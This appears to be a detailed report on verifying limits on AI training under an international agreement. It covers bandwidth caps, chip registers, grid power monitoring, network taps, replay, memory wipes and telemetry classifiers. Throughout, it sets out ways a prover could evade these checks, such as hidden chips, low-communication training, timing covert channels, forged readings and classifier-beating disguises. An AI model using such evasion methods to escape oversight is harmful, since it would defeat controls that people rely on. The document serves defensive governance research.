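Caps on internet connections would make secret training much more expensive, but Rahman thinks a government could not impose them. A fast connection costs almost nothing compared with the chips at each site, and there are too many customers to audit. A cap low enough to matter would have to apply to ordinary homes, which Rahman calls politically unpalatable. Monitoring the traffic is no more promising, because most of it is encrypted and each site in the simulator needs less than 5 MB/s. The average American household can already download at about 39 MB/s and upload at 7 MB/s.

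Rahman's objection concerns public networks and undeclared sites. It doesn't apply in the same way to a cap inside a data centre that inspectors can enter, where the verifier knows which links to limit. Rahman is fairly positive about limits built into the chip, and expects RAND's "Fixed Set" to block the communication that this kind of training depends on, though only on new chips.

A registry ranks highly because spreading chips across sites wastes some of their computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total. That makes it harder to take them from a well-tracked stock without anyone noticing. More sites also mean more people who could report the operation. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman would like a similar scheme for secret training. None of the recommended measures would stop a determined state by itself,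 so Rahman relies on combining them.

### Chips outside the register

Undeclared chips weaken a register as much as they weaken a cap. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not just their share. If an owner with as many chips as Google hid 5% of them, Clymer's figure for a country, it would have 150,000 H100-equivalents. At top speed, those could perform 10²⁴ operations in two hours and 10²⁶ in eight days. If it hid only 0.1%, it could still reach 10²⁴ in four days, though 10²⁶ would take more than a year. A register that covered 99.9% of chips could therefore enforce a threshold as high as 10²⁶ reasonably well, but it could hardly enforce one as low as 10²⁴.

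An owner hiding 150,000 chips would have to spread them across many small sites, because keeping them in one place would attract attention. Sites just under the registration threshold would be the hardest to police, because holding 16 H100-equivalents without registering them would be legal. In Rahman's simulator, two such sites are enough to exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations within two years.

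In April 2026 MIRI revised the draft treaty to make this harder. In low-communication training each site normally holds a complete copy of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. The original definition of a covered cluster measured only computing speed, so a group of chips with a lot of memory for their speed could hold 4,000 GB without reaching the threshold. As MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains, the new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

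Rahman calculates that this reduces the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI describes the increase as nearly double. The change makes cheating more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and Rahman expects most of the benefit to come from the extra sites, people and purchases that investigators could find. An ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 GB and would not need to be registered.

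### Searching through the power grid

A small training site's electricity use could help reveal it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s use about 26 kW including cooling, as much as twenty average American homes. That practically rules out hiding them in a house, and few businesses use power in a similar pattern. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average, but most of those use far less at night than during the day, while training runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load nearly as steady as a training site's.

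Power companies already look for smaller loads than this. To help police find cannabis growers, Sacramento's utility gave them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings at different points on the grid to find cannabis farms that were stealing power, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Each farm used about as much power as a 16-chip site.

A site is much harder to spot behind the meter of a factory or another large customer. Parshall assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 sites, and 2,649 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. A run of 10²⁵ needs only 13 sites, so the same chance would take about 24,000 inspections a year, compared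 with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace-safety regulator carries out.

Smaller runs are therefore harder to catch, as with Shavit's samples. By the same arithmetic, finding one of the two sites in Rahman's 10²⁴ example would take about 91,000 inspections a year. But a very large run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 20,000 H100s. If they were all in one place, they would use 32 MW, which would make the site easy to see by satellite.

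Parshall also tests the memory threshold, using a modified version of Rahman's simulator. Capping memory at 1,280 GB per site raises the number of sites needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations from 13 to 15, and for a run of 10²⁶ from 131 to 298. Finding the larger run would therefore take less than half as many inspections. These results share the simulator's main weakness, since nobody has published a low-communication run anywhere near these sizes.

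Parshall's method assumes that the inspector can trust the meters, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a company that breaks the law. If the government itself is hiding the chips, it controls the meters and decides whom to inspect. The analysis also excludes sites that generate their own power. A rival country would struggle to arrange that many inspections. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia to each inspect the other's nuclear sites 18 times a year.

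### What declared chips are doing

A register would still need some check on how the chips are used. The logged copies of the weights that Shavit proposes would help, but the same chips also run climate simulations and other scientific work. Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to tell these jobs from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the verifier could rule out forbidden training only on the rest.

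The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on constant supervision. It would allow inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in every declared facility, measurements of power and network traffic, declarations of what the chips were doing, and replay of some of that work. The treaty's technical body could also restrict bandwidth between chips to separate permitted inference from forbidden training. If these methods can't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. A country with a large inference business would therefore have good reason to accept a bandwidth cap rather than switch off its chips.

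## The case for using bandwidth as one check among several

A third group of researchers wants governments to register the chips, cap the bandwidth between pods, and add checks on what the capped chips compute. They think a cap is cheap and worthwhile but too weak by itself. It does nothing about chips the verifier hasn't found, and at declared sites it limits only how much data leaves a pod, not what the data is.

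*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the verifier's task into three parts: confirming that declared work was what the prover claims, that it accounts for everything the known data centres did, and that there are no hidden data centres. The added checks deal with the known data centres, leaving the hidden ones to registers and inspections.

### How much capacity a cap leaves

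Let u be the share of the prover's computing power that is undeclared, and let S be the slowdown factor the cap imposes on the rest. The undeclared chips train at full speed and the declared ones at 1/S of it. The share of the original capacity still available for forbidden training is therefore

u + (1 − u)/S

| Undeclared share u | S = 10 | S = 100 | S = 1,000 | Cap that stops all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
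| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If 5% of chips are undeclared, raising the slowdown from 100 to 1,000 reduces the remaining capacity by less than one percentage point of the total, whereas if 0.1% are undeclared, the same change cuts the remaining capacity by more than a factor of five. The undeclared chips and the slowed declared chips contribute equally when the slowdown S = (1 − u)/u, where u is the undeclared share. This is 19 for u = 5% and 999 for u = 0.1%. Beyond that slowdown, even stopping all training on the declared chips would at most halve the remaining capacity. A verifier who suspects that 5% of the chips are hidden should therefore look for them before tightening a cap that already slows training by a factor of about 20.

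The formula overestimates the cheater's capacity in one way, because hidden chips spread over many small sites would not train at full speed. But it may underestimate how much declared chips could help a secret run without sending much data. For example, they could generate practice material for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, while hidden chips calculate the updates. The declared chips would then contribute far more than 1/S of their capacity, which is the main reason to check what they are computing.

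### Estimates of the undeclared share

The figure of 5% is Clymer's judgement, based on the record of intelligence agencies rather than on a model. The agencies' estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads have had a median error of about 15%. Computing power is probably easier to track than missiles, but Clymer thinks outsiders would still struggle to tell whether China had diverted 5% of its stock.

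The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which China begins diverting chips a year before an agreement and the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Its 80% interval for what China could hide without leaving unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the covert project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most sit in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC should lead to the rest.

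These are shares of the world's chips, but the formula uses the share of the prover's own chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's total. If China's share were still an eighth when the agreement began, 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute would be 0.8% to 11% of China's. The two terms in the formula would then be equal at a slowdown of about 120 in the best case and 8 in the worst. A slowdown of 1,000 would therefore be hard to justify against China even on the project's most optimistic figure.

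Smuggling gives some evidence of how many chips can go untracked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. The Chinese government could declare these chips, but the 98.5% figure relies on sellers' records, which probably don't show where the chips ended up. If China left all of them out of its declaration, u would be about a third, and that would set an approximate limit on how far any cap could cut its training capacity.

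### Clymer's three thresholds

Clymer names three checks that would do more than a cap or the existing prototypes. Any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation on declared servers;
- memory wipes every few minutes;
- replay accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of a server's output traffic for hidden data.

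The first threshold comes from the 5% estimate. Once declared work fills 95% of the servers, their spare capacity is no larger than the stock the prover may already be hiding elsewhere. The second depends on a cap of 100 KB/s, at which a small 3 GB model would take more than eight hours to enter a pod. A wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it had arrived. The third relies on published reinforcement learning results, in which performance begins to fall when developers keep only a sixteenth of the data. A channel of 0.01% would force them to keep one part in ten thousand.

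Clymer guesses that these measures would hold for at least a year, during which governments could develop stronger security features inside the chips. The measures might not hold that long if AI systems were already inventing new training methods quickly. The original post mentions no prototype that had reached any of the thresholds. In a later edit, Clymer calls the measures feasible at short notice, particularly replay and a version of the first check that measures memory.

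### Network taps

A tap, unlike a limiter, leaves a record of what passed, so the verifier can later demand an explanation for any part of it. In Cankaya's design, the tap timestamps each message and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes. The verifier receives the hashes and some routing information, while the prover keeps the messages themselves. If the verifier picks a hash, the prover has to produce a message that matches it.

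Taps on the links inside a data centre would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the whole site, at least twenty times as much as taps on its connections to the outside world. Optical fibre is fairly easy to tap, because a passive splitter can divert some of the light. Tapping the copper cables inside racks requires active electronics, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year to prepare to manufacture suitable equipment. The German stock exchange already uses taps built from reprogrammable chips, a type that can process links of 100 GB/s.

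A prover could still hide information in the timing of messages or in header fields that can take any value. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway that changes the timing of every packet and overwrites those header fields with random numbers that both parties help to generate. Splitters let the prover inspect every bit that goes to the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Nobody has yet built the device, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

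The gateway would sit at the edge of the site to keep the results of secret work from getting out, but it cannot stop that work inside. Hidden information could also still enter, since the team does not try to remove it from the text of incoming requests. A bandwidth cap on each pod is a useful complement because it restricts cooperation between pods inside the building, which the gateway does not monitor.

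### Replay and the rounding problem

A hash can show that the record of a message hasn't been altered, but not that a declared model produced the message. A verifier can test whether a declared model did by replaying a random sample of the recorded exchanges. The number of replays needed depends on the share of false records the verifier wants to be able to detect, and hardly at all on the total number of records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random replays have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

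Replay could also settle part of the disagreement over how high to set a cap. The prototypes that Clymer describes tolerate mismatches in about 1% of outputs, so a prover could disguise only about 1% of its traffic. A cap of 10 MB/s, which leaves a busy rack plenty of room, would then limit hidden data to 100 KB/s, the same rate as the lowest proposed cap. With the same 10 MB/s cap and Clymer's threshold of 0.01%, one DeepSeek-R1 gradient would take more than 42 years to leave the pod.

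The tolerance exists because a chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the software and on how many requests the chip handles together. Lucid Computing therefore expects replay to force developers to redesign their software. An earlier method of removing the differences reduced a server's output by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own method.

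Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, challenges the need for a redesign. Cankaya found that repeated runs in two unmodified standard inference programs matched in every bit when they used the same type of chip, weights, software, division of the model among chips, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were a few models stored in compressed integer formats, where the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

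The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip. In one test on a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in part of a layer without error. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 typical exchanges a day would take about 30 server processors, including a tenfold allowance for the extra work of imitation. A much larger sample of very long exchanges might take nearly 3,000, which is still modest compared with a large AI data centre.

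These results cover inference on NVIDIA hardware. Training uses more operations whose order can vary, so a verifier could not yet replay a permitted training run this way unless the developer had chosen software that avoids those operations. The imitation program also handles only dense models, which use every weight for every token, while most frontier models use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya expects the method to extend to these models, and repeated runs of several of them matched exactly.

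### Whose server does the replay

If the verifier controls the server, it can see which program ran and check the weights against a list of approved models. But the prover then has to put its weights, code and users' conversations on a machine it doesn't trust. A strict limit on data leaving that machine protects the weights fairly well. At 125 bytes per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak. But a page of a user's private conversation would take less than a minute, and the key idea behind a new algorithm might not take much longer.

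If the prover controls the server, it can keep all of this private, but the verifier can no longer read the program and can confirm only that some fixed program turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. A training program could do that too. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) addresses this by defining a property, compartmentalization, that inference has naturally and frontier training cannot have. Roughly, the work must divide into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation.

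One of the paper's authors has explained why training fails the test. An inference request of a million tokens needs about 2 MB of input besides the fixed model. Reproducing the final weights of a training run on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much data and computation. The prover could try to divide the run into single steps, but each step starts from the weights and other values left by the previous one. For a large model, these come to 10 or 20 TB, millions of times the input for the inference request.

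Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks while doing frontier training, even with algorithms designed to defeat them. Replay of this kind would let the verifier answer its main question while learning almost nothing else. How well this works depends largely on how small the permitted pieces can be. Services that keep long records of a user's past sessions need more input per request than a simple chat, and every increase in the limit makes cheating easier.

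### Memory wipes

Regularly wiping the machines' memory would destroy the changes to the model that a pod builds up between exchanges in low-communication training. For each wipe, the verifier has the operator fill the whole memory with data that takes time to compute, then asks for the contents of random locations, allowing too little time to recompute them. Correct answers show that the data was stored there, leaving no space for anything else. The operator then reloads an approved model over a fast connection. The verifier learns how much memory the machines have but nothing about what was in it before the wipe.

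Clymer calculates that a 1 GB model hidden in a rack of 100 chips would occupy only 0.005% of the chips' 19,200 GB of memory, so a memory wipe has to cover more than 99.99%. The memory of all the machines must also be full at the same time, or the prover could move the hidden data between them.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a first test, in which engineers erased a disk and more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They then measured a server with NVIDIA H200 chips and scaled the results up to NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. Wiping one tray of a GB200 rack would take about 43 minutes without disks. A full wipe including disks would take around 24 hours, because a GB200 system has about 15 TB of disk space and the disks slow down badly under continuous writing. A drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s averaged about 170 MB/s.

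It is unclear how much memory a wipe would miss. According to a commentary on Plan A, Amodo Design's figures imply that more than 100 TB would go unwiped in each rack, mainly spare capacity inside the disks that the computer cannot normally reach. That could hold more than 70 copies of the DeepSeek-R1 gradient. Amodo Design expects to bring the total below about 1 GB by using a very small operating system. The two estimates seem to count different things, but the disks are a problem under both, and someone who helped write Plan A's verification proposals has suggested keeping them outside the racks.

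That would bring a wipe down to 43 minutes, which is still too slow to repeat every few minutes. An operator willing to lose a tenth of its machine time could wipe each rack about once every seven hours. Between wipes, a pod could receive 2.3 GB at 100 KB/s, or 230 GB at 10 MB/s. Wiping every seven hours might be adequate with the lowest proposed caps, but it would be much less useful with the higher ones. Amodo Design still has to work out how to erase network switches and whether writing to several disks at once would speed up the wipe.

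### Proof that declared work fills the machines

Replay checks a sample of the work that the prover declares, but the same chips might also be doing undeclared work. To check for this, the verifier re-runs some declared requests, records the chip time or memory they use, and scales the result up to all declared work. It then compares the total with the servers' capacity. The difference is the most capacity that the prover could be using in secret.

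A cap and this check reduce the prover's remaining capacity to u + (1 − u)e/S, where e is the share of the machines' time that the declared work doesn't explain. If 0.1% of chips are undeclared (u), the slowdown is 100 (S) and e is 5%, the prover keeps 0.15% of its capacity, compared with 1.1% under the cap alone. For secret work that hardly needs the links, S is close to 1 and the prover keeps 5.1%. Clymer's 95% threshold therefore suits a case where 5% of chips are undeclared. A verifier that had found 99.9% of chips would want the declared work to explain about 99.9% of the machines' time, which looks very hard to achieve.

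One difficulty is that inference rarely uses all of a chip's arithmetic capacity. While a model generates its answer, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, and typical use of the arithmetic units is below 50%, according to the commentary on Plan A. An operator could fill the gap with pointless calculations, but according to the commentary, this probably couldn't raise use to 99% without slowing the service badly. Counting memory may work better, since memory is what limits serving.

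The verifier also needs a measurement the prover can't falsify, and electric power is an obvious candidate because a sensor outside the chip can record it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tightly power readings can bound hidden work. The energy an operation takes varies with the data, the chip, its firmware and cooling. Re-running declared work on the same type of chip in another building removes some of this uncertainty but leaves an error of a few per cent, which might just be compatible with Clymer's 95% but is far too large for 99.9%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a finer measurement, the current flowing into a single H200.

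Power use is a poor guide to what kind of work a chip is doing. For the commentary on Plan A, an AI model wrote a training program whose power use traced the outline of a reclining man on a graph, though not perfectly. The verifier can more reasonably use power to estimate how much work a site is doing, but even this would show a rival how busy the prover's services are, which companies usually keep secret.

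### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that lets anyone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing the secret data involved. It could combine the strengths of both kinds of replay, because the prover would show that a declared model produced a particular output without handing over the weights, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the machine that made the proof.

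In the commentary's experiments on tiny models, proving one output took more than a million times as long as producing it. The author argues that sampling makes this practical. If a data centre set aside 0.1% of its compute, it could prove one token in every billion, and a prover could expect to send about a billion false tokens, or roughly 2 GB at two bytes each, before being caught. But experts consulted by someone who helped write Plan A's verification proposals objected that a proof for one token has to cover all the text before it, which multiplies the compute needed by another 10,000 when that text is about 10,000 tokens long. With the same 0.1% of compute, a prover could then expect to send about 20 TB before being caught, more than enough for several complete models. The experts expect new methods to reduce the compute needed.

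Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic and apply the idea to training. They aim to let a developer prove how much compute a run used, what kind of training it was and which filters it applied to the data, for less than 10% extra cost. Earlier systems could prove only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion weights. If the approach worked at frontier scale, an agreement could permit some training runs and check them, which a bandwidth cap cannot do. Proof systems have had flaws that let a prover certify false statements, so any agreement would need time to test them.

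### Fitting the checks together

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines most of these parts. Taps record all the traffic, and the prover brings random samples of the underlying data into an isolated facility on its own site. Only a short result, in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, leaves the facility. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace this check if their computing overhead fell far enough. Guards and cameras watch the wiring, while memory wipes and accounting for the machines' time make it harder to run hidden work. Cankaya wants the equipment to be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally below 1%.

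This is much more intrusive than a cap, but Cankaya's aim is broader: to identify every run of a model, so that governments could also enforce lists of approved models and forbidden uses. Cankaya thinks simply distinguishing training from inference would not be enough to prevent secret development. Governments that wanted only to stop large pretraining runs might reasonably choose a less intrusive system.

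Frequent random checks work well against a prover that wants to keep looking honest, because it would have to pass every one to hide cheating. But they also produce false alarms, since a software bug or a cosmic ray can cause a mismatched hash just as cheating can. A government that treated every error as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system together to learn which errors are normal, and to agree in advance on how to investigate the rest.

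Baker and colleagues expect provers to find ways round the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. They see taps, power sensors and features inside chips as separate layers, alongside whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The human layers need no new technology and could start first, though it is hard to know how well they would work where staff are loyal or afraid.

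## Whether traffic separates training from inference

Every proposal that uses bandwidth assumes that training sends far more data between pods than inference does. The gaps of 93,000 and 1.5 million in the worked comparison come from calculations for very large models. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran training and inference on real chips and measured the traffic.

### The July 2026 prototype

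The test used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips and 160 GB of chip memory. A single 12.5 GB/s Ethernet link connected the servers. Within each server, the chips exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed in a well-equipped A100 server.

A small program on each node read the network counters every 15 seconds. After studying graphs of their own runs, Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. For steady traffic the hourly alert is stricter, since 2 GB an hour is only 0.56 MB/s. It also catches a run that sends its data between readings, which the first alert could miss.

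| Work | Model | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a small Mixtral | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training that synchronises every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | None for long periods, then spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Text answers | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Bursts of up to 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Wan 2.2 | Less than images, in widely spaced bursts |

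Ordinary training sent at least 2,000 times as much data as the 1 MB/s limit allows, while text inference used about a hundredth of the limit. The training figure is so high partly because Sarbakysh and Moskvin spread one copy of the model over all four chips, so every step moved weights as well as gradients across the link between nodes. With a full copy in each node, the traffic would have been lower, though each step would still have produced a 16 GB gradient.

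The only attempt at evasion used DiLoCo, in which the two nodes averaged their updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the model kept improving. The run still triggered the alert because traffic spiked far above 1 MB/s at each exchange. A run that moved 100 GB would also trigger the hourly alert unless it lasted at least 50 hours.

These totals also roughly show what a hard limit would do. The ordinary run needs about an hour and a half to send its 10 TB at 2 GB/s. Under a limit of 1 MB/s it would need nearly four months, but the DiLoCo run could send its 100 GB in about 28 hours. The limit would slow ordinary training by a factor of about 2,000 and DiLoCo by only about 20, well short of the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart aim for. The slowdown would be greater in a faster pod, which would finish its 500 steps sooner but have just as much data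 to send.

The prototype is good evidence that a simple meter can pick out ordinary training that spans several nodes, but much weaker evidence about work near the threshold. The models fitted on one or two chips, whereas commercial services often spread a model over dozens. The training jobs adjusted existing models rather than training new ones, and the low-communication test covered only the basic method. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention but did not test Streaming DiLoCo and SWARM, which may need even less traffic. They also left out reinforcement learning and methods that update only a small part of a model. They want future research to look for realistic worst cases, both training that sends unusually little data and inference that sends an unusually large amount.

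### Ordinary work that exceeds the limit

Some legitimate work sends as much data between chips as training does. If high traffic only triggers an alarm, this work can continue while the verifier investigates. A hard cap on bandwidth blocks it, so the operator has to reorganise the work or ask for an exception.

Loading a model is the simplest example of inference exceeding the bandwidth limit. In the prototype, the first inference run exceeded it before answering any requests, because the weights had to be sent to the chips. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB, 70 times the hourly allowance. The whole DiLoCo training run sent less than 140 GB, so capping the size of an exception for loading weights would not be enough to rule out training.

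Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading moves data only one way, whereas training needs traffic both ways. A verifier could allow large transfers into a pod while tightly limiting what leaves it. Cankaya notes that some data centres put stored files on a separate network, while others send them through the same switches as users' requests. Where the storage network is separate, the verifier could open it only for approved loads. The verifier could also tap it to see which weights the operator saves, since regularly saving new weights is a sign of training.

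Image generation came close to the limit even in the small test. At one request every two seconds, its bursts reached 700 KB/s, so twice as many requests would have pushed it over 1 MB/s. An hour of continuous traffic at 700 KB/s would have totaled 2.5 GB and triggered the hourly alert. Video used less bandwidth because the chips spent longer computing each clip, but that advantage will shrink as chips and models get faster.

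The prototype's 1 MB/s limit is also more generous than it seems, because it applied to a node of only two chips. At the same rate per chip, a rack of 72 would get 36 MB/s, which is about a third of Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s per rack and several hundred times Clymer's 100 KB/s.

Some ways of serving a language model also need fast links between servers. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts, a type of model that sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. Operators can serve such a model faster by spreading the parts over 16 or 32 chips, but then activations have to travel between those chips for every token. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, this traffic stays inside the rack on a 72-chip GB200 NVL72, where each chip can send 900 GB/s. Eight-chip B200 servers have to send it over the network between servers, at 50 GB/s per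 chip. An owner of smaller servers would need either a larger pod with fast links inside it or a slower way of serving the model.

Passing KV caches between racks is the hardest of these cases. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, or about 0.5 MB per token at two bytes per number. The cache for a 10,000-token prompt is about 5 GB. In Scher and Thiergart's estimate of low-communication training for the same model, each pod sends 8 GB about every ten minutes. An operator who moved one such cache every ten minutes would produce a similar amount of traffic, and a busy service might move one every second. A verifier could not distinguish this inference traffic from low-communication training by volume alone.

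Inference software is increasingly designed for clusters with such links. AMD's guide to serving models across several servers, *vLLM distributed inference with MoRI*, uses a separate network card for each of a server's eight chips and includes steps for setting up a fast back-end network. Keeping each cache within a rack or a small group of racks seems feasible for most services, but nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow a large provider's service.

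Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, can work within Lucid Computing's ceiling of 1.8 MB/s for text if their tools run outside the pod, as Lucid proposes. Each request then has to contain the whole conversation so far, but the ceiling already includes this repetition, because a pod cannot use text faster than it can read it. Agents that look at screenshots need more bandwidth, because images take 50 to 150 bytes per token. If the tools ran inside the pod, traffic would depend on what the agent downloaded, and one 2 GB software package would use up the prototype's hourly allowance.

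A contributor to Plan A's verification proposals worries that if the limit on traffic into declared pods is generous enough for images or video, a hidden site could use it to send them updated weights, and the pods would then generate training data for the next update. At 125 MB/s, a full set of DeepSeek-R1 weights would arrive in three hours, and a small update would take much less time. If the secret run mainly needs to send data into the pods, a tight limit on outgoing traffic would not make up for a loose limit on incoming traffic.

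Experiments are harder to accommodate than services because many of them are training runs. A model with a billion weights has a 2 GB gradient, so a researcher who trained one across two nodes would reach the hourly limit with a single exchange. The prototype did not test experiments. An agreement could permit small experiments, but metering the links cannot show whether the traffic belongs to a small model or to part of a large one. A simpler approach would be to let each company declare a group of chips for research that is too small for a frontier run, with no traffic cap but closer supervision.

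Scientific computing can also send a lot of data between chips without training anything. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere among many chips, and chips handling adjacent regions exchange the conditions along the shared boundary at every time step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such programs either. A hard cap would make large simulations impractical, so governments would have to exempt some sites and find another way to confirm what those sites were doing.

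### Evidence from the chips themselves

One way to resolve an ambiguous alarm is to look at how the chips behave. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect AI training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They trained it on 1,404 runs across nine chip models, including 65 scientific simulations as well as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training samples.

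Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier with 20 types of disguise, improving it after each of five rounds. They left one type at a time out of the classifier's training data and measured how often it caught that type. The rate fell below 90% for five of the 20. The hardest disguises came from an attacker who had a copy of the classifier, and the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the training disguised this way. When training ran on several chips together, it caught at least 99.6%.

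Energy use helps a verifier tell training from inference. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as reading it. An operator can disguise training by mixing it with other work or leaving the chips idle part of the time, but this slows the run. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the slowdown would make the disguise uneconomic at frontier scale. A government that cared more about secrecy than cost might still accept the slowdown.

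Sensors outside the chip give similar results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, placed a probe on the power supply of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of making training resemble inference. For each one, they fitted the classifier using examples of the other three, and it detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

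*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a program that learns only what idle chips and declared inference look like and flags anything else, because a verifier cannot collect examples of every possible cheat. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When an operator alternated training with declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. A prover could undermine the method by corrupting the recordings of declared work that the program learns from.

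False alarms become a serious problem when these methods are used at a large site. The current sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with an error rate of 3%, would wrongly flag about 300 of 10,000 chips at any moment. They note that a regulator can adjust the threshold, though fewer false alarms would mean more missed training.

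Combining the signals should help, because a large run occupies many chips at the same time, while random errors usually affect only a few. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate when most chips in a pod trigger alarms together. It could also use chip readings only where traffic had already crossed a limit. Nobody has tested either arrangement on a large commercial site. Doing so would require recordings of real work with reliable labels, which AI companies have little reason to publish. Public research centres could supply some. One proposal is to start with Alps, a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips on which researchers are building an open model.

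These methods also assume that training and inference will keep behaving differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become less reliable as developers use more computing power for inference and find better ways to adapt models after pretraining.

### Whether the verifier can trust the reading

A prover can cheat a meter by changing its readings or by sending data over a link the meter does not cover. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore want the prover to guarantee that the meter covers every link and that nobody has altered its readings.

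Their own software produced readings that were easy to fake, and it monitored only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server, not the separate network that staff use to manage the machines. They suggest that security hardware in the server could sign the readings. This would make forgery harder, but the verifier would then have to trust the hardware's maker and trust that the hardware could resist a well-equipped attacker.

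Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has the same weakness, because its nine readings come through software that the owner of the chips controls. A cloud customer cannot easily change the readings, but the owner can. To prevent this, they say the chip would need a protected path for the readings, a signature on each one and proof that the monitoring program is genuine. An external probe avoids the chip's software, but someone still has to make sure it stays attached to the right chip.

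Running the limiter on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory, takes it out of the server's main software. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, for example, has 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. Amodo Design's 2026 limiter runs on DPUs and is designed for single trays, the removable units that each hold a few of a rack's chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see its success as further evidence that interconnect limits are practical.

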